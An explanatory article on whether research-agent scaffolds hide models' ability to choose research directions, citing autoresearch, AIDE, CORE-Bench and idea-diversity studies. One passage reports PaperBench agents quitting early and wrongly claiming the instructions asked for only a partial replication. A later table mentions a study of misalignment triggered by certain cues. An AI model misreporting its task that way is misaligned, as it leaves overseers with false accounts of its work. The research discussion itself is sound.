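# Do research-agent scaffolds hide AI models' ability to choose research directions?

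## What a research-agent scaffold is and how it can limit planning

An AI research agent is a computer system that carries out research, usually in machine learning, with little or no human help. It consists of a large language model and a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text, such as an idea, a piece of code or a comment on a result. The scaffold (some authors write "harness") is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. The model cannot run an experiment on its own, so the scaffold runs the model's code, returns the output and calls the model again.

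Such agents can now do most of the engineering in a machine-learning project, but they are much worse at choosing what to work on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe agents that completed all the engineering for two research questions but dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours of a six-day run and never made real progress on either question. The model may have poor research judgment, or it may have better judgment than the scaffold let it use, in which case a new scaffold could remove the weakness without a new model. It is hard to tell which from published results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that developers routinely report gains from scaffolds, but few studies directly measure how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

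### One turn of the loop

The division of labour is easy to see in *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small public system in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The system has three main files. The first contains the data preparation and scoring code, which nobody changes. The second, train.py, contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third, program.md, contains plain-English instructions that a human writes.

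The agent reads the instructions and the current train.py. It proposes a change, such as a different learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model), edits the file, and starts a training run, which stops after five minutes. It then reads the score, which is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training; lower is better. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved and discards it otherwise. The loop repeats about twelve times an hour, or about a hundred times a night.

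Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. The same 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

In this setup the model writes the proposals and the edits. The scaffold consists of an off-the-shelf coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, which supplies the tools for changing files and running commands, and program.md, which supplies the research procedure. Karpathy calls the default program.md a "bare bones baseline" and expects people to rewrite it to find instructions that give faster progress. So disappointing results from an overnight run with the default file are evidence about one model under one fairly minimal set of instructions.

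### Proposing, choosing and abandoning

A research direction is the question, hypothesis or family of methods that a researcher pursues through a series of experiments. In the autoresearch project, one direction might be to replace the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model's weights. Another might be to make the model shallower, so that more training steps fit into five minutes. Setting a direction means proposing candidates, choosing among them, and deciding when to abandon the current one. Execution means implementing, running, debugging and analysing experiments once the direction is fixed.

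An agent fails at execution when, for example, its code crashes because two arrays have mismatched sizes. If it instead spends eighty of its hundred nightly runs making small changes to the learning rate, the failure is in planning, and most of the night may be wasted even if every run works.

In practice, the loop's rules settle some questions of direction. Suppose the agent tries a new optimizer but keeps the learning rate that suited the old one. The first score will quite likely be worse, and the loop will then discard the edit. A human researcher would tune the new optimizer for a few runs before judging it. The keep-or-discard rule allows this but doesn't prompt it, so the agent moves on, leaving a bad score on record for what may have been the best idea of the night. Computer scientists call this keep-or-discard method greedy search, in which the program keeps one current solution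 and accepts a change only if it improves the score.

Other scaffolds leave fewer choices to the model. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) closely examines one of them, AIDE, an open-source agent for machine-learning competitions. At every step, a fixed policy decides whether the model should draft a new solution from scratch, debug a broken one or improve a working one, and an improvement must be a single small change. The policy, not the model, decides whether to give up on an approach and start afresh.

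### How a scaffold can produce what looks like bad judgment

The basic autoresearch loop goes from reading the code to editing it, with no step for comparing research directions. An agent in this loop might adjust the learning rate immediately, then adjust it again, without ever listing alternatives. Because the loop doesn't call for a comparison, this behavior doesn't necessarily show that the agent is impatient or short of ideas. Au and colleagues found a stronger constraint in agents that build models for tables of data. The prompts for drafting, improving and debugging commonly include an explicit instruction to skip exploratory data analysis, the ordinary step of looking at the data before modelling it. Agents that skip this step under those prompts are following instructions.

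Lifting the ban might not help much. The same researchers pasted a deliberately wrong data analysis into the prompts of AIDE and a second agent, ML-Master, which should have lowered the scores of any agent that relied on it. Scores changed inconsistently and by statistically insignificant amounts. A language model acting as judge found that AIDE acknowledged the analysis in only 21% of cases and let it affect the choice of input variables in 5%. An agent that notices an analysis is bad should ignore it, but the 21% figure suggests that the agents mostly did not engage with the analysis. This points to a weakness in the model, or at least in the one tested, GPT-5-mini, which is far from the strongest available. The experiment also tested only whether agents use someone else's analysis, which is less demanding than doing their own.

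A scaffold can also limit planning by prompting the model for ideas too few times. If it prompts only once, the observer sees one proposal, probably a conventional one, and concludes that the model had nothing better. That inference is reasonable for a person, who has usually considered and rejected other ideas before bringing one to a meeting, but a model may not have considered any alternatives before its single reply. It could have produced a better idea on a later request. When Au and colleagues raised the number of initial drafts in AIDE from 5 to 20, results improved with the model unchanged. More requests help only to the extent that the answers differ, however, and Au and colleagues also report that language models often write nearly the same program repeatedly, so twenty drafts can contain far fewer distinct ideas.

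Limits on steps, time or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, which determine the bill) can cut exploration short in less obvious ways. Karpathy sensibly fixed every training run at five minutes so that the scores would be comparable, but this means that a change that improves the model slowly at first and more later will score worse. An agent that drops such a change has read its evidence correctly, but it has still discarded a direction that an hour of training would show to be good.

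A limit on the whole run can do the same when something else uses up the budget. In one two-hour AIDE run on a rainfall-prediction task, from experiments by Au and colleagues, the model called a library function with an argument that the installed version no longer accepted. The scaffold had no way to pass that lesson from one attempt to the others, and 72 of the 74 attempts failed. The run produced little more than a single standard model, which scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers added a shared list of known errors and their fixes, 31 of 39 attempts worked, and the agent arrived at a weighted combination of three models that scored 0.952.

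The list contained facts about the software environment and no modelling ideas, so the better approach came from the same model once it had working attempts to build on. Anyone who saw only the weaker submission would have blamed a lack of imagination. This is one hand-picked pair of runs. Across 163 runs, the correlation between the number of working attempts and the final score was only 0.22, so wasted budget explains some weak solutions but clearly not all.

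*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents replicate published AI papers, found that most models under its basic scaffold used the submit tool to finish early, usually claiming that the instructions asked for only a partial replication. Early finishing became much rarer under a modified scaffold that removed the tool and asked the model at each turn for only the next step. This change has a drawback for choosing research directions, because a model asked only for the next step has little occasion to consider whether its plan is any good.

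An observer who suspects a limit should check whether the run hit it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their API budget (the money set aside for calls to the model) unspent, so a lack of money can't explain why they settled early.

### Elicitation, and the CORE-Bench case

Researchers who test AI systems call this problem under-elicitation, meaning that a model scores lower on a test than it could with a better setup. Elicitation means getting a model to show the ability it has, through prompting, tools, search, more computation or light training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, does this. Its techniques include prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line, generating several candidate answers and keeping the best, and having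 several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

It also says the aim is to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities. Unlocking reveals what the model could already do, while enhancing may add something it could not. This difference matters a great deal when deciding whether the weakness is the model's or the scaffold's, though it hardly matters to an evaluator who wants to know what a dangerous system might achieve.

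*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a test configuration unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited that capability.

CORE-Bench shows how large the effect can be. The benchmark gives an agent the code and data of a published scientific paper, and the agent must set up the software, run it and answer questions about the results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models through the same tests, had been using a scaffold of its own called CORE-Agent. With it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then tried the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. As the team confirmed in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the score rose to 78%. (The 95% in some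 accounts of the episode comes from correcting the grading of eight tasks and dropping a ninth that nobody could reproduce any longer. The scaffold accounts for the step from 42 to 78.)

Other models responded differently:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |

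Under CORE-Agent, the older Opus 4.1 beat its successor by nine points, and a reader of the leaderboard would have concluded that Anthropic's newer model was worse at this work. The team did not know why, but had two guesses. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed low-level instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have gotten in the way of a stronger one. If the second guess is right, it should worry anyone who judges research agents by their planning, because a scaffold written to keep an older model on track could be holding back a newer one.

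Later comparisons also find large effects. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran three models on a revised CORE-Bench, each under three scaffolds. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task was solvable under at least one scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model under five coding scaffolds, which together solved 184 software issues. The best single scaffold solved 147, and only 52 were solved under all five. Part of this effect is probably due to repetition, since a model will solve more in five attempts than in one, even if the scaffold stays the same.

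Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, avoided that problem by comparing average accuracy. On the harder questions in GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files, the choice among three scaffolds changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The weakest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the control loop doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from more structure on these harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction, so scaffolds may not matter less as models improve.

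### Why a doubled score does not settle the question

CORE-Bench tests execution. The agent gets a paper whose question, method and data are already chosen, and it has to get the paper's code running and report the results. It makes choices along the way, such as whether to repair a broken dependency or work around it, but it never has to propose a hypothesis or give one up. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) distinguishes fully open tasks, which test whether an agent can discover the method, from heavily scaffolded ones, which test whether it can execute and adapt the method. A model's score could rise from 42% to 78% on execution without any improvement in discovery. The case does show that a capable team, testing in good faith, can miss nearly half of what a model can do, but it doesn't show how much anyone is missing of models' ability to choose research directions.

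Another obstacle to carrying the result over is that CORE-Bench is a verifiable task, meaning that an automatic metric scores the output. An open-ended task has no fixed metric, and the agent must also decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues sort existing evaluations of AI research into these two categories, and most of the well-known ones, including autoresearch, are verifiable. All the scaffold comparisons above also use verifiable tasks, whereas complaints about poor research judgment come largely from open-ended ones.

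The autoresearch project can supply both kinds. "Lower the score" is verifiable. "Find out why some changes that help this small model don't help a larger one" is open-ended, because the agent would have to decide which changes to examine, how many model sizes to train and what would count as an explanation.

On the verifiable version of the task, a scaffold can make up for weak choices by running many experiments. About 680 of Karpathy's 700 experiments led nowhere, but this hardly mattered because the score identified the 20 that worked. The open-ended version has no such score, so the agent has to judge the ideas itself. A scaffold that produces ten times as many ideas gives the agent ten times as many to judge, which may not help if judgment was the weak point.

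The evidence is so one-sided mostly because of cost. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out that a benchmark needs precisely specified tasks and automatic checking, which also make it cheap enough to run many times. Their own trial of a long real-world task, in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's store, cost about $1,000 for one run. Anthropic's attempt to have Claude write a compiler cost about $20,000. Comparing scaffolds takes many runs because results vary so much from one run to the next. Au and colleagues needed over a thousand two-hour runs, and they used a small, cheap model because a frontier model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. An open-ended version of that study would also need experts to read and grade every result.

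## Four explanations for agents' weak choice of directions

Few experiments vary the scaffold on open-ended research, so people can reasonably disagree about why an agent chooses directions poorly. Some think that scaffolds hide an ability the model already has. Others think that the model lacks judgment and that a new scaffold won't change much. A team at Anthropic blames the fixed workflows that many scaffolds impose. Some apparent successes may not count, because an automatic score or a human-written list of directions determined the choice.

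### Scaffolds hide ability

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad*, makes the general argument. An overhang here is ability that a model has but that nobody has yet brought out. The post points out that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what people now know it can do. People found out by prompting it, building scaffolds for it and studying its internals. Developers now race to train the next model and put much less work into the current one, so each model probably has abilities that its developer has missed.

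The post doesn't discuss research directions, but a commenter who mostly disagrees with it provides a link to them. The commenter thinks the overhang has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and should bring out most of its easily reached ability on the kinds of task used in training. But the commenter grants that models may well be under-elicited on messy real-world tasks with hard-to-check objectives, and choosing a research direction is among the hardest tasks to check.

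Another commenter points to AI Village and VendingBench, two projects in which agents pursue long, loosely defined goals such as running a small business. The commenter attributes much of the agents' bungling there to lack of elicitation, because Claude Code makes far fewer such errors in the commenter's experience, and guesses that its scaffold has had at least ten times as many hours of work. Someone replied that models may be worse at operating a graphical computer than at coding, which would make the comparison weak evidence that elicitation is the cause. The same objection applies to research, since choosing directions may be harder than coding as well as having received less elicitation effort.

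Research scaffolds seem to give agents little room to choose a direction. According to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a paper on how AI systems form research proposals, current AI scientists generate ideas either in a brief step before execution or during execution, when the agent proposes its next change to working code. Few people have measured the choice of direction. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) notes that most attempts to measure or train research taste (the sense of what is worth working on) have models predict later outcomes such as citation counts. It proposes giving the model a research context and asking it which direction to pursue next.

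Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* that idea diversity, meaning how much an agent's proposals differ from one another, improves performance on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. If they are right, a scaffold that has an agent propose one idea and then start coding lowers the agent's performance.

If this view is right, an unchanged model should produce better directions once the scaffold prompts it for more proposals, has it compare them and gives it time to test several. A commenter on the forum post suggested a more demanding test of whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level with the best possible elicitation. If they could, much of the apparent progress in research judgment would have been available earlier.

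One sceptic in the thread had watched models fail at difficult bugs and unfamiliar code in ways that seemed "raw-intelligence related", and doubted that scaffolding could help much. Another recalled that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had worked hard on scaffolds for its own benchmarks and gained little compared with waiting six months for better-trained models. The post's author replied that a sceptic's failure to name an untapped ability proves nothing, because in three years people will know how to get more from today's models, as they now do with the models of three years ago. That's fair, but it makes the general claim very hard to refute. The narrower claim about research directions is easier to test because it is specific about what scaffolds leave out.

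### The model lacks judgment

Kirgis and colleagues make the best-developed case that the deficit is in the model. They gave agents resources whose absence might otherwise explain a poor choice: six days, $3,000 for model calls, GPUs, web access, several sources of AI-written criticism, and instructions to explore before settling on a direction. The agents still settled early. The researchers write that the agents' failure to abandon bad approaches was "not because of a scaffold limitation". An agent could give the question to a subagent, a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the failed approach. Agents routinely used subagents for other jobs but rarely for this purpose.

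The scientists who ran the original studies found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and close to what they had tried first themselves, and the researchers don't claim that the agents lacked ideas. In the researchers' account, the trouble began when experiments went badly. The agents rejected promising hypotheses based on small or artificial datasets, and when reviewers objected to the experimental design, the agents added caveats without changing it. A scaffold that asks for more ideas at the start would not address either mistake.

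Kirgis and colleagues also consider what they call "scaffold overhang", the possibility that a broken tool, a missing instruction or a missing checker holds back a capable model. Their main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. They repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a different scaffold, and saw many of the same failures. They add that a similar OpenClaw setup produced the team's iPhone app, so the scaffold can evidently support long tasks. These are good reasons to doubt that a fault peculiar to OpenClaw explains the result, but weaker reasons to rule out a fault common to both setups, because the Codex agent received nearly all of the same instructions.

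If the model is at fault, it should make the same errors in different scaffolds, and switching to a better model without changing the scaffold should reduce them. More time or money alone should make little difference. Kirgis and colleagues expect extra days would have produced a longer paper with the same central weaknesses, although they tentatively think more reasoning within each call to the model might help.

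The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, committed to an early conclusion, thought too short-term, or saw only familiar uses for their tools. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that ideas from language models cluster in narrow regions, and suggests that this may be a structural property of current models that adding more agents won't fix. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares agents' proposals with the research that human communities went on to publish, attributes the weakness more to deciding how to pursue a topic than to knowing which topic to pursue. It reports that richer context and larger groups of agents did not remove the weakness.

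None of this implies that scaffolds are irrelevant. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators whether a stronger scaffold for current models could fix the problem if agents failed to reach even a moderate standard. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the team's leaders, leave open how quickly targeted training and better scaffolds might overcome the limits. They also disclose that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will soon improve itself explosively. This is relevant because evidence of weak research judgment would help their side.

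### Prescribed workflows get in the way

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built their own agents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents, parallel copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The team tried giving the agents a sensible-looking workflow (propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick check, run the full training, analyse the results and repeat), but they did worse with it than with no workflow.

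Their explanation is that the right order of work depends on the idea. Suppose that an idea for the training procedure works only if the strong model is already confident about most examples. A researcher would spend ten minutes checking that assumption before training anything. An agent in a fixed pipeline has no step for this check, so it goes from its plan to a full training run even though the assumption may be false. Wen and colleagues report that without prescribed steps, the agents ran the quick check first and started full training only if the assumption held.

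The same reasoning counts against choosing ideas too early. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, progress became much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards a few familiar methods, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. An agent that had committed to such an idea kept using computation on it after the first bad signs, when it would otherwise have switched to something else.

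Wen and colleagues make a related argument against evolutionary search, in which a program keeps a population of ideas, selects among them by score and alters the survivors. Because the program uses only the score, it may drop a whole direction when a run fails because the updates to the model's weights grew out of control. An agent that reads the training log can instead lower the learning rate and try again. They also expect agents' advantage to grow, because agents get better at reading logs with each new model while the selection rule stays fixed.

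On this view, removing steps should help, especially for stronger models, and compulsory planning should either do nothing for a capable model or make it worse. Some support comes from a guess that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had held back a newer model on CORE-Bench. Starace found the opposite pattern, with a strong model doing better when structure was added. That doesn't directly contradict Wen and colleagues at Anthropic, because the tools also differed in Starace's comparison and Wen's team never proposed taking tools away. Their agents had a shared forum, access to stored copies of one another's code, and a service that scored their submissions.

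Wen and colleagues describe these lessons as preliminary, drawn from development logs and not validated at full scale. One of their main experiments also complicates the idea that less structure is better, because agents that were each assigned a different starting direction did better than agents that chose their own. The team's position is easier to defend as a claim about the order of steps, that agents should be told roughly where to look but not how to proceed.

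### The scaffold does the choosing

When agents do better with assigned directions, the improvement may not be a sign of hidden ability to choose directions. If a person wrote the list of directions and an automatic score picked the winners, the model may have contributed competent execution but little judgment.

Nobody has defended this explanation as a complete theory, but several sources contain parts of it. One commenter on the overhang post objected that elicitation often means a human writing detailed instructions for one task, which "takes away from how much the AI is doing". Kirgis and colleagues observe that agents can't produce a set of hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by hill-climbing (improving a score in repeated small steps). Wen and colleagues conclude from their own success that the bottleneck in this kind of research moves to designing evaluations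 that agents can safely hill-climb. They regard this as good news, though it also means that a person has to do the part that requires judgment.

Testing proposals against a reliable score can greatly raise an agent's chance of finding a good one, even with the same model and the same ideas. Suppose that 3% of an agent's proposals are good, roughly the hit rate in Karpathy's two-day run, and that each proposal is independent of the others. If the scaffold tests a hundred proposals, the chance of finding at least one good one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the agent has to choose a single proposal without a score, and can't tell good from bad, its chance is 3%.

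If scaffolds replace judgment in this way, the gains should disappear when testers withhold the score or remove the list, and they should not carry over to tasks that come with neither.

Wen and colleagues reply that the missing ability may not matter. They write that if taste means only that the chosen directions turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs "taste or just diversity". An elegant method can easily lose to a crude one, and a team that tries enough different methods will find out which works better. Human scientists rely on results too. *rTaste* (2026), a study of early-stage research judgment, describes a researcher as someone who runs a small test of a direction and uses the result to decide whether a larger study is needed. So it is legitimate for an agent to defer to an experiment. But the researcher in that description chose the experiment and decided what result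 would justify going on, and in a scored task someone else has already done much of that.

### Where the explanations disagree

Everyone expects a longer list of proposals to contain a few more good ones, if only by luck, but they disagree about how many of the additions will be new. If scaffolds hide ability, repeated requests should keep producing different and better directions. If models' ideas cluster for structural reasons, further requests should soon add little, and new prompts shouldn't help much. Wen and colleagues would add that a proposal's quality depends partly on what the agent learns while trying it, so a list written in advance may understate what the agent can do.

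A good proposal is of little use to an agent that can't recognise it. *rTaste* reports that agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them. Kirgis and colleagues suspect the opposite gap, because AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts and so apparently recognised poor work that the agents couldn't improve. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. If models can recognise good directions, a scaffold needs only to ask them and act on the answer, but asking won't help if they can't.

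Search is the most direct test of whether a score is replacing the model's judgment. Tree search keeps many partial solutions and chooses which to extend. When every branch gets a reliable score, it can use those scores to choose. Without them, the model has to rank the branches itself, and search should help only to the extent that its ranking is good. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a related case by hiding the scoring function from two models that were designing experiments. The models' efficiency, measured as computation needed relative to human experts, roughly halved, but with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had also kept access to the score, which put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison.

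Predictions about compulsory planning conflict. Those who think scaffolds hide ability expect it to help, while Wen and colleagues would expect it to hinder agents. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents ignore instructions about exploration, so agents may also skip the planning phase, in which case a null result wouldn't show whether planning helps. An agent's behaviour can also change without a clear improvement in its results. When Jaffe and Sherburn made a model keep thinking between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run, but the measured gain in efficiency was too uncertain to distinguish from no gain.

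The remaining dispute is about what to count, and an experiment can't settle it alone. Consider three lines that someone might add to Karpathy's program.md:

- "List five different directions and compare them before editing anything."
- "Tune every new optimizer for ten runs before judging it."
- "The learning rate is fine, so work on the optimizer."

The line about listing directions contains no knowledge of machine learning, so most people would credit the model with whatever followed. The line about the learning rate contains a conclusion that a human reached. The advice to tune each optimizer is harder to classify, because it is general good practice that a model could probably recite if asked, yet an agent that needs the reminder lacks something a good researcher has. A commenter on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay argued that budgeting time, deciding when to stop exploring and judging when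 work is good enough look more like properties of the whole system than of the model. Someone who accepts that will count a scaffold's reminders as part of the agent's ability, and will be less interested in whether scaffolds hide the model's ability.

### Which explanations can hold together

Several of these accounts are compatible, because proposing, choosing and abandoning directions can each fail for a different reason. Scaffolds could hide models' ability to propose directions while the models remain poor at choosing between them. This is consistent with Kirgis and colleagues' account, which praises the early hypotheses but criticises what the agents did with them. A scaffold could also impose useless steps and omit a useful one, so a person can agree with Wen and colleagues about rigid pipelines and still want the agent to compare directions before it starts. These two positions conflict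 only if the comparison is compulsory.

The explanation that the models themselves are poor at choosing directions fits especially well with the idea that scaffolds do the choosing, because a score would make up for poor judgment. The two best-known cases point that way. Wen and colleagues' agents succeeded and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed, even though the latter used a newer Claude model in the main runs. Neither team imposed a detailed research pipeline. The obvious difference is that the successful agents had a score to improve and a list of directions to start from. The research problems also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

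The same gain can't come both from the model's hidden judgment and from a scaffold that substitutes for it. If an agent chooses better directions after a change of scaffold, and keeps doing so once the score and the list are removed, the judgment was probably the model's. If it goes back to adjusting the learning rate, the better choices came from the scaffold.

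## Whether one request for ideas understates what models can propose

A scaffold that asks a model for one research idea gets only one of the ideas the model might have proposed. Asking again is the easiest remedy, but how much it helps depends on how often the model proposes good ideas and how often it repeats itself.

### Coverage

Let p be the chance that a single proposal is good. The chance that it is bad is 1 − p, and if k proposals are independent, the chance that all of them are bad is (1 − p)^k. Coverage is the chance that at least one is good:

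coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of a model's proposals were good, coverage would be 5% for one proposal, about 23% for five and about 96% for 64.

The 96% figure depends on the 64 proposals being independent. If they contain only 13 distinct ideas and the rest are rewordings, the model has in effect made 13 attempts, and coverage falls to 49%. Another 64 rewordings of the same 13 ideas would not raise it.

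The formula also assumes that p is the same for every problem. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success per proposal on half of its problems and no chance on the other half. Its average p is 10%, so the formula gives a coverage of over 99% at 64 proposals. Its actual coverage would soon level off at about 50%, because it would never succeed on the second half.

An agent that proposes some good ideas must still be able to pick them out, because choosing at random from its 64 proposals gets it a good one only 5% of the time.

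### Guessing a paper's missing experiments

An informal experiment from 2026 measured something close to coverage on real research. The experimenters had Claude Opus 4.8 break four AI safety papers into separate claims. They kept each paper's main finding and hid the rest, which left 7 to 12 hidden follow-up experiments per paper. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI then read the shortened papers and tried to predict the hidden experiments in lists of 4 to 64 proposals. Each proposal had to name something to vary, something to measure and what the result would establish. Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal matched a hidden experiment. The standard was strict about the factor varied, but a proposal could match even if it predicted the opposite result.

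Each range below runs from the weakest to the strongest model on that paper, and each model's figure is an average over four lists. The last column gives the number of hidden experiments that at least one model found.

| Subject of the paper | Hidden experiments | Found by one model with 4 proposals | Found by one model with 64 proposals | Found by all models combined at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
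| Teaching values from a written specification | 8 | 0.2–2.2 | 2.5–6.5 | 8 |
| Noticing that someone else wrote part of the model's answer | 12 | 1.0–3.2 | 5.0–8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment during pretraining | 9 | 0.2–2.5 | 2.8–5.2 | 7 |
| Misalignment that appears only with certain cues | 7 | 0.0–1.0 | 1.2–2.0 | 2 |

On the first three papers, a short list clearly understates what the models can propose. GPT-5.5 found 2.2 of the 8 experiments in the paper on specifications when it made four proposals, and 6.0 when it made 64. Claude Fable 5 went from 0.2 to 4.2 on the same paper, so a tester who stopped at four proposals would have concluded that it had almost no idea how to continue the research.

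The gains are much smaller than independent proposals would give, though. With four proposals, Opus 4.8 found 3.0 of the 12 experiments in the second paper. If each further batch of four had the same one-in-four chance of finding any given experiment, sixteen batches would find nearly all 12. With those 64 proposals, Opus found 5.5 (and 6.0 with only 32, a difference well within the noise). The later proposals probably largely repeated the earlier ones, even though the instructions told the models to keep their proposals distinct. There were probably also some hidden experiments that Opus would hardly ever think of. The published totals can't separate these two effects.

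Combining the models' lists turned up more of the experiments. All eight experiments on specifications appeared in at least one list, although no model averaged more than 6.5, so some models could propose experiments that others missed. The combined figures are not a fair estimate of what one model could do with 64 tries, because pooling several models' lists includes many more proposals.

The fourth paper suggests that asking more often is not always enough. Its main finding was that a model trained on a mixture of harmless and harmful recipes could look well behaved until a question contained cues from the harmful ones. Five of its seven hidden experiments concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers train a model on bad behaviour under a prompt that asks for it, so that the behaviour is less likely to appear without the prompt. No model connected the main finding to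 inoculation prompting in any list. The experimenters then revealed one of the inoculation results and asked three of the models to continue. These models proposed the nearest extension in roughly one run in four, but never proposed the two more distant experiments in 35 runs.

The score measures agreement with what one group of researchers happened to do, so this apparent limit may not be real. Some of the unmatched proposals were sensible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested giving the trained model to a tester who had never seen its training data, to find out whether the tester could discover the cue. A supervisor would probably be happy with that idea, but it received no credit.

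The stronger models did not clearly lead either. With 64 proposals, Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers, and GPT-5.4 slightly outscored GPT-5.5 on the first paper. Results varied more between papers than between models, which would be surprising if proposing good experiments depended on general ability. The experimenters suggest that GPT-5.5, which did best overall, may simply propose the kind of experiment that human authors tend to run.

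A researcher building a similar test objected that the experimenters gave every model the same fixed instructions, so the results may understate what the models can propose. The researcher also objected that there were only four papers, and only four lists for each combination of model, paper and list length. This left some results very uncertain, such as the smallest model's 3.5 on the first paper, which had a margin of 3.3 either way. The researcher also noticed that the experimenters had flagged two older models as having memorised a paper that appeared after those models' training data ended. The experimenters accepted that their check for memorisation was poor, though both sides doubted that memorisation explained the results.

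The choice of judge is another weakness, because Opus 4.8 extracted the claims, hid them and judged the matches while also being one of the models tested. Its scores were mediocre, so it did not obviously favour itself. But GPT-5.5 extracted 1.2 to 1.5 times as many claims from the same papers, so a score of "6 out of 8" depends partly on which model extracted the claims. The rise in scores from short lists to long ones is easier to trust than the ranking of the models, because the same judge scored both lengths against the same hidden claims.

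### How often models repeat themselves

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) contains the best-known measurement of repetition. The researchers had an agent write 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics in language-model research. They converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8 (a score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction). Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, until the total number of distinct ideas almost stopped growing.

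The harm from repetition depends on how rare good ideas are. If one idea in twenty is good, 200 distinct ideas already give coverage of practically 100%. If one in a thousand is good, 4,000 independent ideas would give coverage of 98%, while 200 give only 18%. So repetition does the most harm in the search for unusual ideas, which are presumably what a research group wants from asking a model many times.

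The 5% survival rate comes from much older models and shouldn't be quoted as a property of today's models. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* covers over 300,000 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Letting these models reason for longer before answering increased the average distance between ideas on the same keyword by 13% to 36%. Model judges detected no change in originality, feasibility or clarity.

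The researchers tried Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, which encourages it to include less likely ones. At the lowest reasoning setting, this prompt produced at least as much variety as the ordinary prompt did at the highest setting, and used at least 80% fewer reasoning tokens. Since the model itself was unchanged, this is good evidence that a single ordinary request understates the range of ideas a model can produce. It is weaker evidence about useful ideas, because the researchers leave open whether the measured distances correspond to differences that a scientist would care about.

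The papers a scaffold gives a model also affect how much its ideas repeat. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, generated 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics with ten open-weight models. For each request, they supplied either no literature or the titles and abstracts of eight papers, selected by one of five methods. Five ideas written from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than five written without literature. But for four of the five selection methods, ideas pooled from different sets of papers were 10.2% to 18.1% more varied than those written without literature.

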